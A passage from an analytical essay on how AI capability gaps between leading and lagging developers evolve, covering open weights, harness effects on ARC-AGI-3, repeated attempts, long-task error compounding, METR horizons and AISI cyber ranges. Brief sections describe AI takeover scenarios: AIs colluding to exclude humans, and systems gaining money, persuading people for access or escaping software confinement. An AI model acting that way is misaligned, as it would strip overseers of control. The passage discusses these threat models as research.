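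Open-weight releases are the hardest for a leader to undo, because nobody can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded. More autonomy makes these models more useful to followers, who can run as many copies as their computers allow without a seller monitoring them. Epoch AI's estimate of an average four-month lag suggests that open models keep followers from falling very far behind but don't let them catch up fully. Developers may stop releasing weights if autonomy makes them too valuable or too dangerous to give away. But developers that are already behind have less to lose by releasing, so open releases could continue after the leader stops publishing anything useful.

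### Keeping the best model inside

The leader could keep GPT-8 for its own researchers and sell a weaker general model, a strong but narrow one, or only the products that GPT-8 makes. If serious AI research takes a lot of computing power, the leader could also limit how much customers use GPT-8.

In 2008 Hanson imagined a company, UberTool, that keeps its best tools to itself, uses them to make better tools, and enters the market only when it can dominate most industries. The closest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse the public had seen, along with hypertext and video conferencing. Yet the tools don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving its tools. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the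 early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson thinks this is because good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

That reply is weaker for AI. A company whose agents do its research could have very many users in-house, and it could pay for them by selling an older model. It would still learn little about how its best model performs in a hospital or a law firm, but it might not need that knowledge to build a better AI researcher.

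Competition gives the leader a stronger reason to sell its best model when another firm is close behind, because the leader will lose customers to that firm if it holds the model back. If the others are far behind, the leader's second-best model still outsells theirs, so it loses little by keeping its best one secret. Competition therefore does the least to keep the best models on the market when followers most need access to them.

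A delay before release would also hold followers back, and how far depends on what determines the length of the delay. Suppose a new generation takes three months to develop and the leader releases each model when the next one is ready. Followers who rent the latest release are then one generation behind. If research speeds up so that a generation takes one month, the delay shrinks to one month and followers are still one generation behind. But if safety testing keeps the delay at three months, they are three generations behind.

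### Near-equals can still be dangerous

Yudkowsky told Hanson that it is much easier to argue that AIs won't race ahead of each other than that AIs as a group won't race ahead of humans. If the AIs didn't care about people, he thought, they could easily agree to cut humans out, and every AI would gain. Hanson answered that AIs would need institutions such as property rights to keep the peace among themselves, and that exterminating humans would threaten those institutions. This protection for humans looks weak, since human societies have often protected property for some groups while denying it to others.

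Christiano doesn't find gradual progress reassuring. His slow takeoff still lasts only a few years, and the world changes quickly throughout. Competition between equally advanced projects also makes one part of the safety problem harder, because a safe system has to compete with others whose developers may have taken less care. If one project is far ahead, its system may only have to stop dangerous rivals from being built.

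Countries can also find it harder to agree to stop when they are nearly equal. In Gan's model, two countries pause AI development and each watches for secret work by the other. A follower six months behind would normally need 12 months to reach the paused leader's level, which gives the leader time to find out and respond. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. If only the leader caps the risk it takes each month, it becomes less likely to cause a catastrophe itself, but the overall risk to the world rises because the follower can catch up when both systems are already highly capable.

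## The case that resources and permissions will matter more than the model

Computing power also affects how well a model works after training. Two companies can rent the same model and get very different results if one gives it a good memory, a large computing budget and access to the company's bank account, while the other gives it only a text box. Some people therefore expect that once AI systems act alone, the important differences will be between deployments, meaning a model together with its harness, budget and permissions.

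### Intelligence and power

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the word "intelligence" conflates capability with power, which is the ability to change one's environment. Modern people differ little in biology from their ancient ancestors, but their knowledge and tools let them alter the planet's climate. Likewise, a very capable AI system could have little power if its owner only lets it write text for a person to read. Narayanan and Kapoor want safety work to concentrate on stopping capability from turning into power, for instance by giving each system only the permissions its task requires.

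Resources and permissions matter more as AI systems act more independently. Someone working with a chatbot makes up for what the model lacks. They remember what they tried yesterday, run the code, log in to the accounts and notice when the work has stopped making progress. An agent working alone has only what its harness and its owner provide, so a poor memory that a chatbot user would hardly notice can ruin the whole job.

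Computing power at the time of use is another such resource. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord considers what would happen if developers improved performance mainly by using more computing power each time someone uses a model, instead of training bigger models. Open-weight releases and model theft would then matter less, because whoever downloaded or stole a model would still have to pay for the computing that makes it good. Capability would vary among users of the same model according to how much each could spend. Ord also considers the possibility that developers use the extra computing during training, where the work of a slow, expensive system helps train a better one. In that case, a developer with a larger computing budget one year could have a better model the next.

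### One model, two scores

The clearest measurement of what a harness can do comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which the nonprofit published in early September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how few actions a model needs compared with people, so 60% doesn't mean that it solved 60% of the games. ARC Prize ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two harnesses and at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks:

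| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter harness | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

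The best scores in the two harnesses are 37 points apart, though they come from different effort settings. The gap is 36 points when both use max effort and 45 when both use high. ARC Prize runs each test only once, so chance may explain some odd results, such as the model scoring higher with no reasoning than with a little.

The Standard harness gives every developer's models the same minimal interface, and a model carries forward only the notes it writes for itself. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between requests, and when a conversation grows too long, replaces the older part with a summary (OpenAI calls this compaction).

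Five weeks earlier, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained why this helps so much, using an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plan behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but ARC Prize's runs of Astra fit the explanation. Where Astra solved a game in both harnesses at the same effort, the adapter runs used about half as much text and finished 3.7 times faster.

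Spending more didn't make up for the Standard runs' lack of memory. Every adapter run cost less than every Standard run, and the worst adapter score, with reasoning switched off, was 34 points above the best Standard score. "Resources" is therefore too loose a word for what the harness adds, because $50,000 of computing in the Standard setup bought far less than $17,000 with the adapter.

### Is the harness worth more than the model?

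ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 a score of 30.16% in July. Astra's 62.7% is about 33 points higher, which is less than the 37 points between Astra's two harnesses. But ARC Prize tested Opus 5 only at high effort. At that effort, Astra scored 54.8% in the Standard harness, about 25 points above Opus 5, and Astra's two harnesses were 45 points apart.

This comparison assumes that Opus 5 also ran in the Standard harness. ARC Prize didn't name the harness in July, but it announced regular reporting of adapter scores only with Astra, so the assumption is probably right. Even so, the test conditions may have differed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, people disagreed about whether ARC Prize had tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If Opus 5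 kept some of its reasoning between moves and Astra didn't, the 25 points understate Astra's lead. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts general settings that any customer can use but not software built for the benchmark. He conceded that using different settings for different developers creates "a potential parity issue", but he thinks this is acceptable if testers report the settings and the cost.

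Readers can easily mistake a difference between harnesses for a difference between models. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a widely repeated comparison, which TNW had also published, between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Astra's figure came from the adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92.

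GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 were almost equal on older tests. In ARC Prize's *Results*, both score 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, whose puzzles a model answers in one go, and they are two points apart on the harder ARC-AGI-2. On ARC-AGI-3, where a model has to act over many steps, Opus 5 leads by 22 points. Some of that gap was probably due to lost memory rather than a difference between the models. OpenAI reported a score of 38.3% for Sol, but this doesn't show that lost memory explains the whole gap, because Sol was tested on the public games and Opus 5's 30.2% comes from a set that ARC Prize keeps private. Sol scored 7.8% on the private set in the official harness. If the two settings roughly tripled that score too, Sol would reach about 22%, which would reduce Opus 5's lead to 8 points.

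Opus 5 also improves with different software. The developers of Strands Agents, a kit for building agents, report that it scored 99.95% in a harness that lets it run code and search a log of the game. According to TNW, Opus 5 completed every level in a harness built by Nvidia. Both claims come from companies with software to promote, and a model that can run code is taking a different test from one that can't. If the Strands figure holds on comparable games, though, the change of harness raised Opus 5's score by about 70 points, nearly three times the gap between Opus 5 and Astra at equal effort.

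### When more attempts can replace a better model

Money can help more directly when it pays for extra attempts. In October 2026, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis reported an average cost per task of $1.27 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and $10.04 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which were three points apart on its index. A customer could buy seven attempts by Sol for the price of one by Opus 5.5. The index doesn't measure what those seven attempts would achieve together. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company generally scores models on their first attempt and averages the results when it repeats a question.

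If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose, with invented figures, that the expensive model succeeds 60% of the time and the cheap one 30%. Seven attempts by the cheap model would include at least one success 92% of the time. Even if its success rate were 13%, seven attempts would include a success 62% of the time, slightly more often than one attempt by the expensive model.

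Real attempts aren't independent, since a model that doesn't understand a problem tends to fail it every time. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown et al., 2024) gave a DeepSeek coding model 250 attempts at each of a set of real software faults. The model solved 15.9% of them with one attempt and 56% with at least one of the 250. The best system given a single attempt at the time solved 43%, so repetition let a weaker model overtake a stronger one. But if every problem had carried the same 15.9% chance, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them, whereas the model failed every attempt at the remaining 44%.

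The software faults came with tests that showed which attempt had worked. Without such a check, the user can't tell which of the seven answers is right, and choosing one at random is no better than a single attempt. Taking the most common answer helps with arithmetic but not with a business plan. Brown and colleagues found that majority voting and models trained to pick the best answer gained little from additional attempts beyond several hundred.

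Checks also make mistakes. Suppose that a check passes every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and that the user keeps trying until an answer passes:

chance that the accepted answer is right = p / (p + f(1 − p))

The share of accepted answers that are right doesn't depend on the number of attempts. If the check passes 10% of wrong answers, that share is 81% for the cheap model and 94% for the expensive one. At October's prices, an accepted answer would cost about $3.40 from the cheap model and $15.70 from the expensive one. Many customers would therefore choose the cheap one, but a customer who needs 94% can't get it from the cheap model with this check, however much they spend. If the check passes more than about 29% of wrong answers, the cheap model's accepted answers are right less often than a single unchecked answer from the expensive model, even with unlimited attempts.

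Kapoor and Narayanan, who separate capability from power, found with Benedikt Stroebl that this limit matters in practice. Their *Inference Scaling fLaws* (2024) evaluated models on two sets of programming problems whose tests miss some errors. Weaker models produced more wrong programs that passed the tests, so no number of attempts would let them match a single attempt by a sufficiently strong model.

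Extra attempts are also harder to use when an agent acts on the world. A company can't reverse six wrong payments as easily as a programmer can delete six failed versions of a program. AutomationBench-AA, a test run by Artificial Analysis, puts agents in simulated versions of office software such as Gmail and Salesforce, and gives no credit for a task if the agent breaks something it should have left alone. If each attempt had a 5% chance of doing such damage, seven attempts on live accounts would have about a 30% chance of doing it at least once. Extra attempts are easier to use when looking for security flaws in a private copy of a program, because each attack visibly works or fails and a failure does little harm. A cheap model with a large budget could therefore be more dangerous in that kind of work than its index score suggests.

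### Stronger models may use the same resources better

Giving every model better tools can widen the capability gap between them, because a strong model may get more out of the same tools and budget than a weak one does.

Astra's behaviour gives reasons to expect both effects. In the Standard harness, it wrote unusually dense and precise notes in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next. A model that takes good notes loses less when the harness discards its reasoning, so a harness with a better memory should help weaker note-takers more. But ARC Prize also tested Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that let it write and run programs. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a route-finder, then added programs to handle combat, track moving patrols and check its predictions against what happened. A weaker model with the same permission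 to run code might not come up with such programs.

The scores don't show which effect is larger. Retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 36 for Astra at max effort, so the stronger model gained more points, but Sol's score almost tripled while Astra's rose by a little over half. The two models also played different sets of games, and Astra could have gained at most 37 points.

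Models haven't converged since ARC Prize began using the adapter. By late November 2026, scores on its list ranged from 100% for GPT-6.2 to 3% for Claude Haiku 5.5, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 72%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 35% and Grok 4.7 at 10%. The list doesn't include which harness produced each score. If the low-scoring models also had their developers' memory features, those features helped them very little.

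The best evidence that the gap can narrow comes from giving a weak model the strong one's knowledge. Agno's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* describes ten runs with models from six families, in an open-source system where agents learn from each other's notes. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37% alone and 96% with manuals written by GPT-5.6, less than four points behind GPT-5.6 itself. It also needed only a third as much text per game. Agno makes software for building agents, so this is again a company's own claim. If the manuals covered the same 25 games that Gemini then played, they were closer to a walkthrough than to a lesson in solving new puzzles, though that could still be very useful to a business whose tasks repeat.

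*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), by Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, is a broader study that varies both the model and the harness. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, in areas including coding, web navigation and customer service, for a total of 21,730 attempts. More reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most of the comparisons, which doesn't fit the expectation that capability rises with spending. No person helped the agents, so the study can't show whether the harness matters more at high autonomy than at low. METR's comparison of its old and new evaluation software has the same limitation.

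### Who grants the permissions

A company can buy a better harness or more attempts, but someone has to decide what the agent is allowed to do with them. Benchmarks mostly give every agent the same permissions. In the office-work test with the most weight in Artificial Analysis's index, every agent works offline in a sealed copy of a computer for up to 500 turns. This makes the comparison between models fair, but it doesn't measure what a company would gain by letting an agent send emails and sign contracts.

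Letting an agent act without approval could easily increase its output more than switching to a better model would. Suppose, with invented figures, that a strong agent takes two minutes over each decision and then waits 28 minutes for a person to approve it. It makes two decisions an hour, while a weaker agent that takes six minutes and needs no approval makes ten. If most of the weaker agent's decisions are good enough, its owner gets more done, and the owner of the stronger agent has a reason to drop the approvals too. Competition may therefore lead owners to grant more permissions even if they would all prefer to keep the checks. Developers can slow this down by reserving a model's most dangerous abilities for approved customers, but they have less control over what those customers let the model do.

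Bostrom and Yudkowsky would object that a capable enough system won't need anyone's permission. It could earn money, persuade people to give it access, or find flaws in the software that confines it, and so gain power that its owner never decided to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction is most useful for systems that can't get around the limits people set, and those limits become less reliable as the systems improve. When Astra could run its own code in PRO-LONG, ARC Prize saw no evidence that it tried to break out of the sandbox. This is mildly reassuring, though a puzzle game gives an agent little reason to escape.

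## Do longer unassisted tasks magnify small differences?

An agent that no longer waits for approval works faster, but nobody catches its mistakes. On a long task, one early mistake can spoil everything that follows, so two systems that differ only slightly in how often they make mistakes might differ greatly in how often they succeed. Simple arithmetic supports this for tasks of moderate length, but it also shows that the gap shrinks on very long tasks, because both systems almost always fail.

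### How small errors add up

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from step accuracy, the chance p that a system gets one step of a task right. To keep the mathematics simple, they assume that p is the same at every step, that the steps are independent, and that the system never repairs a mistake. The chance of completing H steps without an error is then p^H. To find the task length at which the system succeeds with probability s, they set p^H equal to s and take logarithms of both sides:

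H = ln(s) / ln(p)

A system with a step accuracy of 99% has a 50% horizon of about 69 steps. At 99.9%, the horizon is about 693 steps. When accuracy is close to 100%, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so a system that makes a tenth as many errors can do tasks ten times as long.

Tests of single steps would show these two systems less than one percentage point apart. Short tests can also make progress look slower than it is. A system has to halve its error rate to double its horizon, so successive doublings raise its step accuracy from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%, then to almost 99.9%. Each gain in accuracy is half the size of the one before, even though the horizon doubles each time.

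Now add a reviewer who checks every step and corrects 90% of the errors, which leaves error rates of 0.1% and 0.01%:

| Task length | Reviewer | System with 99% step accuracy | System with 99.9% step accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | Yes | 90.5% success | 99.0% success | 8.5 points |
| 100 steps | No | 36.6% | 90.5% | 54 points |
| 5,000 steps | Yes | 0.7% | 60.7% | 60 points |
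| 5,000 steps | No | practically 0% | 0.7% | under 1 point |

Removing the reviewer widens the gap between the stronger and weaker systems by about 45 points on the 100-step task. On the 5,000-step task, it almost eliminates the gap, because the weaker system was already failing with the reviewer and the stronger one also fails without it. The effect switches from widening the gap to narrowing it at about 770 steps.

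In this model, removing the reviewer has almost exactly the same effect as making the task ten times longer. The gap in success rates peaks at about 70 percentage points in both cases, at around 255 steps without the reviewer and around 2,560 with the reviewer. Autonomy therefore widens the gap most on tasks that the stronger system can finish alone but the weaker one can finish only with the reviewer's help.

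Measuring the gap in horizons gives yet another result. The two systems have 50% horizons of about 690 and 6,900 steps with the reviewer, and about 69 and 690 steps without it. Removing the reviewer therefore leaves the ratio at ten but reduces the difference from about 6,200 steps to about 620.

The example assumes that the reviewer catches the same share of both systems' errors, but a stronger system's mistakes may be harder to spot. If the reviewer caught only half of the stronger system's mistakes, the gap on the 100-step task with review would be under 5 points instead of 8.5, and removing the reviewer would widen the gap by more than in the original example.

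Errors also compound only when a single error ruins the whole job. If the job is to process 1,000 separate invoices, the weaker system gets about ten wrong and the stronger one about one. The gap in their accuracy is 0.9 percentage points however many invoices there are. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* makes the same distinction when it defines a long task, counting 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task in METR's sense is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

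### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues also measured how long real models keep going on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. They tested four sizes of Qwen3, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, and three sizes of Gemma 3, from 4 to 27 billion. The models had to answer without working through the problem first.

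All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the larger models kept a correct total for many more turns than the smaller ones. Even the best, the largest Qwen3, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. A model with a constant step accuracy of 99% would not have reached that point until turn 69. The models' accuracy fell as the task went on, whereas the formula assumes it stays constant.

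The models remained nearly perfect over long runs when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them. They made most of their mistakes when they had to look up a number while keeping track of the total. This resembles ordinary agent work, in which the agent has to remember what it has already done while it deals with the next step.

One cause of the decline is that a long record is harder to use than a short one. Sinha and colleagues suspected another, that models imitate their own mistakes. To test this, they set the share of wrong answers in the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. The more wrong answers they put in, the more often the model got the next step wrong, an effect they call self-conditioning. With a clean record, models of more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, so size had largely solved the problem of long records.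 But the same models became less accurate when the record contained errors.

Self-conditioning makes a reviewer more valuable than the formula implies, because correcting one mistake also prevents some later ones. But it can't explain why the models' horizons were so short, because Sinha and colleagues count a task as failed at the first mistake, and until then the record contains no mistakes to imitate. The effect matters for jobs where an agent could still recover from a mistake. A weaker agent that slips earlier will do more of the job with its own errors in the record, so its chance of recovering may be worse than its step accuracy suggests. Sinha and colleagues reviewed failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% of the failures looked like self-conditioning, though they warn that deciding which steps were correct is subjective.

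Models that think before they answer don't seem to make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. This may be because their developers trained them by reinforcement learning, which rewards a correct result rather than a likely continuation of the text. The test also removed the thinking from earlier turns, so each turn was closer to a fresh start. Gemma 3 models, which are not thinking models, still imitated earlier errors when asked to reason step by step. Telling models to check their earlier totals had mixed results, partly because they made mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns helped, but this works only when the latest total is all the model needs.

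Since the leading agents now think before they act, self-conditioning probably widens gaps between them less than it would have between older models, but large differences in task length remain. Sinha and colleagues measured how long a list of numbers several leading models of 2025 could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula holds, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Gemini about one in 540. Their step accuracies would then differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, although GPT-5 could handle a list 18 times as long.

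These figures are rough because cost limited the tests to 20 to 50 runs per model. An agent that could write a one-line program would add up either list without error. The right tool can therefore remove much of what makes long tasks hard for a model alone, as the effects of memory and code on ARC-AGI-3 scores also suggest. Nobody helped the models in any of these runs, so the experiment measures the effect of task length but not the effect of losing a person's help.

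### Do agents fail at a constant rate?

Real jobs aren't divided into equal steps. Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* measures them by how long they would take a person. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute of that time. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and its half-life is its 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

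Ord's model predicts that the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. His model fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

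The required success rate can change which system is ahead. On the same tasks, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% horizon of 173 minutes, so Opus 4.5 led by a factor of 1.7. But METR's statement, reposted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gives the OpenAI model an 80% horizon of 32 minutes, slightly longer than Opus 4.5's. An owner who could inspect the results and discard the failures would therefore have chosen Opus 4.5, but had no clear reason to if they wanted to leave the agent alone and be fairly sure of success. The estimates are very uncertain, though. The 95% interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from less than two hours to more than twenty.

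METR explained that Opus 4.5 did relatively well on longer tasks, which made its curve flatter. Commenters on the post checked the individual results and found that it had succeeded on about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours and about half of those lasting four to sixteen hours. Most of the two-to-four-hour tasks involved cybersecurity. The model probably found them hard because of their subject, but in the curve this difficulty appears as an effect of their length.

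Mistakes on very easy tasks also flatten the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) measures this effect for Claude Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon, the headline figure, fell from 12 hours to 9. Better results on short tasks lowered the 50% horizon because METR fits a single curve to tasks of every length. METR had also been using a setting that made all its curves slightly too flat, and it corrected this in March 2026, after publishing the figures for Opus 4.5.

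Ord has since given up the constant rate. The change of mind came from a reanalysis of METR's data by Gus Hamilton (2026), who used a more flexible curve from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long people live and how long machines last. With h for the 50% horizon and t for the length of the task, it is:

chance of success = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's half-life model. If κ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9, and about 0.37 for the people METR had timed. More capable models had lower failure rates overall, but κ didn't improve with capability. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord is persuaded by the consistency of the result across models, but he remains puzzled by Opus 4.5, whose κ looks ordinary despite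 the large difference between its two horizons.

A falling failure rate could mean that an agent that gets through the first part of a job has understood it and is less likely to go wrong later. It could also come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord pointed out in his first essay. Suppose an agent's failure rate is constant within each task but higher on some tasks than on others. It will fail most of the hard tasks early, so nearly all of its successes on long tasks will be on easy ones. The average failure rate then falls with task length even though the agent never becomes more reliable during a job.

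METR's results for GPT-5 fit this second explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an independent 50% chance on each attempt, it would succeed six times out of six on fewer than 2% of the tasks. So a large part of its failures came from tasks it couldn't do, rather than from random slips on tasks it could. If so, the gap between two agents on long jobs depends heavily on which obstacles each can get past, and a reviewer who only corrects slips would do little to close it.

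### Why the shape of the curve matters

Whether longer tasks magnify differences depends on which curve is right. Compare two agents with 50% horizons of one hour and two hours, and give both a 16-hour task:

| Assumption | One-hour agent | Two-hour agent | How many times as likely the two-hour agent is to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate (Ord's half-life model) | 0.0015% | 0.4% | 256 |
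| Falling failure rate (Hamilton's curve, κ = 0.6) | 2.6% | 8.9% | 3.5 |
| METR's curve, average slope | 8.3% | 14.2% | 1.7 |

The last row uses the average slope of about 0.6 from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With this slope, each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. If both agents have this slope, the better one's odds of success are 1.8 times the other's whether the task takes one minute, one hour or 16 hours. This ratio doesn't grow with task length, whereas under a constant failure rate it grows enormously.

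The data are evidence against a constant failure rate, but they don't show which of the other two curves is better. Hamilton compared those two for 14 language models, and each fitted better for seven. METR tested how well several more curves predicted an agent's results on families of tasks that it had left out of the fit. A version of its usual curve that gives every agent the same slope predicted best. METR thinks estimating a separate slope for each agent adds more noise than information. This is some evidence that weaker agents' performance doesn't fall faster than stronger agents' as tasks get longer, at least when measured by the odds of success on METR's tasks. It also suggests that Opus 4.5's poor 80% horizon may have been partly noise.

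The curves differ most at high success rates, which an owner would want before leaving an agent unsupervised. According to Ord, an agent's 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Two agents with well-measured 50% horizons could therefore differ by an unknown amount in how long they can safely be left alone.

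Hamilton also notes that METR's longer tasks are generally harder. The data contain too few long, easy tasks and short, very hard ones to separate the effects of length and difficulty. An agent that fails an eight-hour task may have lost track of the work or met a problem it would also have failed in a ten-minute test. Sinha and colleagues avoided this problem by making every step equally easy, but nobody needs an agent to do the task they used.

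### Measuring the strongest agents

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The set has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. In the January 2026 version, only 31 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. Once an agent completes most of the long tasks, few failures are left to show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, so the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the curve.

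A few tasks can greatly change the estimate of a model's horizon. METR estimated Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at almost 12 hours using the whole task set, but at 7 hours and 11 minutes after removing the public tasks, which developers could have seen. Most other models' horizons changed by only 5% to 10%, so a large part of Opus 4.6's lead depended on the public tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a group of five AI research tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are probably genuine because Opus 4.6 is also good at similar work elsewhere.

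The estimated task lengths are another source of error. METR compared its estimates with the times of people who later did the same tasks, and calculated that 80% of the estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, which raises the measured horizons of the strongest agents. METR's rough correction would lower those horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out a reduction anywhere from zero to 60%. Treating every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task lowers recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and affects older models less, so some of the measured gap between new and old models is probably due to overestimated task lengths.

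### Short and long cybersecurity tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same models on both short and long cybersecurity tasks. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, compares two open-weight models with earlier closed ones. The short tests were 70 narrow tasks, each requiring a particular skill, at four levels of difficulty. The long test was a cyber range, a simulated company network in which an agent has to complete a chain of 32 steps on its own. AISI estimates that the chain would take a human expert about 20 hours.

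On the narrow tasks, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the range, the longer test, it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the narrow tasks, but on the range it fell below Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been a leading model for this kind of work.

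This is what we would expect if longer tasks magnify differences, and the evidence is more convincing because it happened with both open models. AISI reports broadly similar results on its other ranges. But it treats the range results as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it has only a few ranges. It ran each model ten times on this one.

The change from four months to seven may also exaggerate the difference in performance. AISI measures a lag by finding an earlier model with similar results, and leading models come out only every few months. If GLM-5.2 fell just short of Opus 4.6 on the range, the next comparison was Opus 4.5, and the lag jumped by about three months. The average number of steps completed would better measure how much further behind GLM-5.2 was.

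It is also unclear whether small errors were accumulating. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 through step 11 and then stalled. On average, it had reached step 7 using slightly less text than any other model. If it had been making slightly more mistakes all along, it would probably have fallen behind gradually. It may instead have lacked a skill needed for the next step, in which case a hint from a person might have let it continue. AISI points out that the results can't show whether a model stalled because it lacked cybersecurity skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

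If an open model stalls at a particular step because it lacks one skill, a person with that skill could help it past the step, and the lag on the range would overstate how much time defenders have. If the model instead loses track of long plans, a helper would have to supervise it throughout. AISI didn't test either kind of help. Its range also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results are weak evidence of how the models would perform against a well-protected company. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

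Lower prices could offset some of the lag. At advertised prices, a full-length run on the range cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Someone could run DeepSeek's model about 70 times for the price of one Opus run, though extra attempts would add little if it kept stopping at the same obstacle.

### A new index and a wider gap

A larger change appeared in October 2026, when Artificial Analysis revised its Intelligence Index, which combines nine benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, a Chinese news report on the revision, says the strongest open model trailed the leader by 3 points in version 4.3 and by 12 in version 5, where Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58. Moonshot had promised to release Kimi's weights but hadn't yet done so. The best models that people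 could download scored 32.

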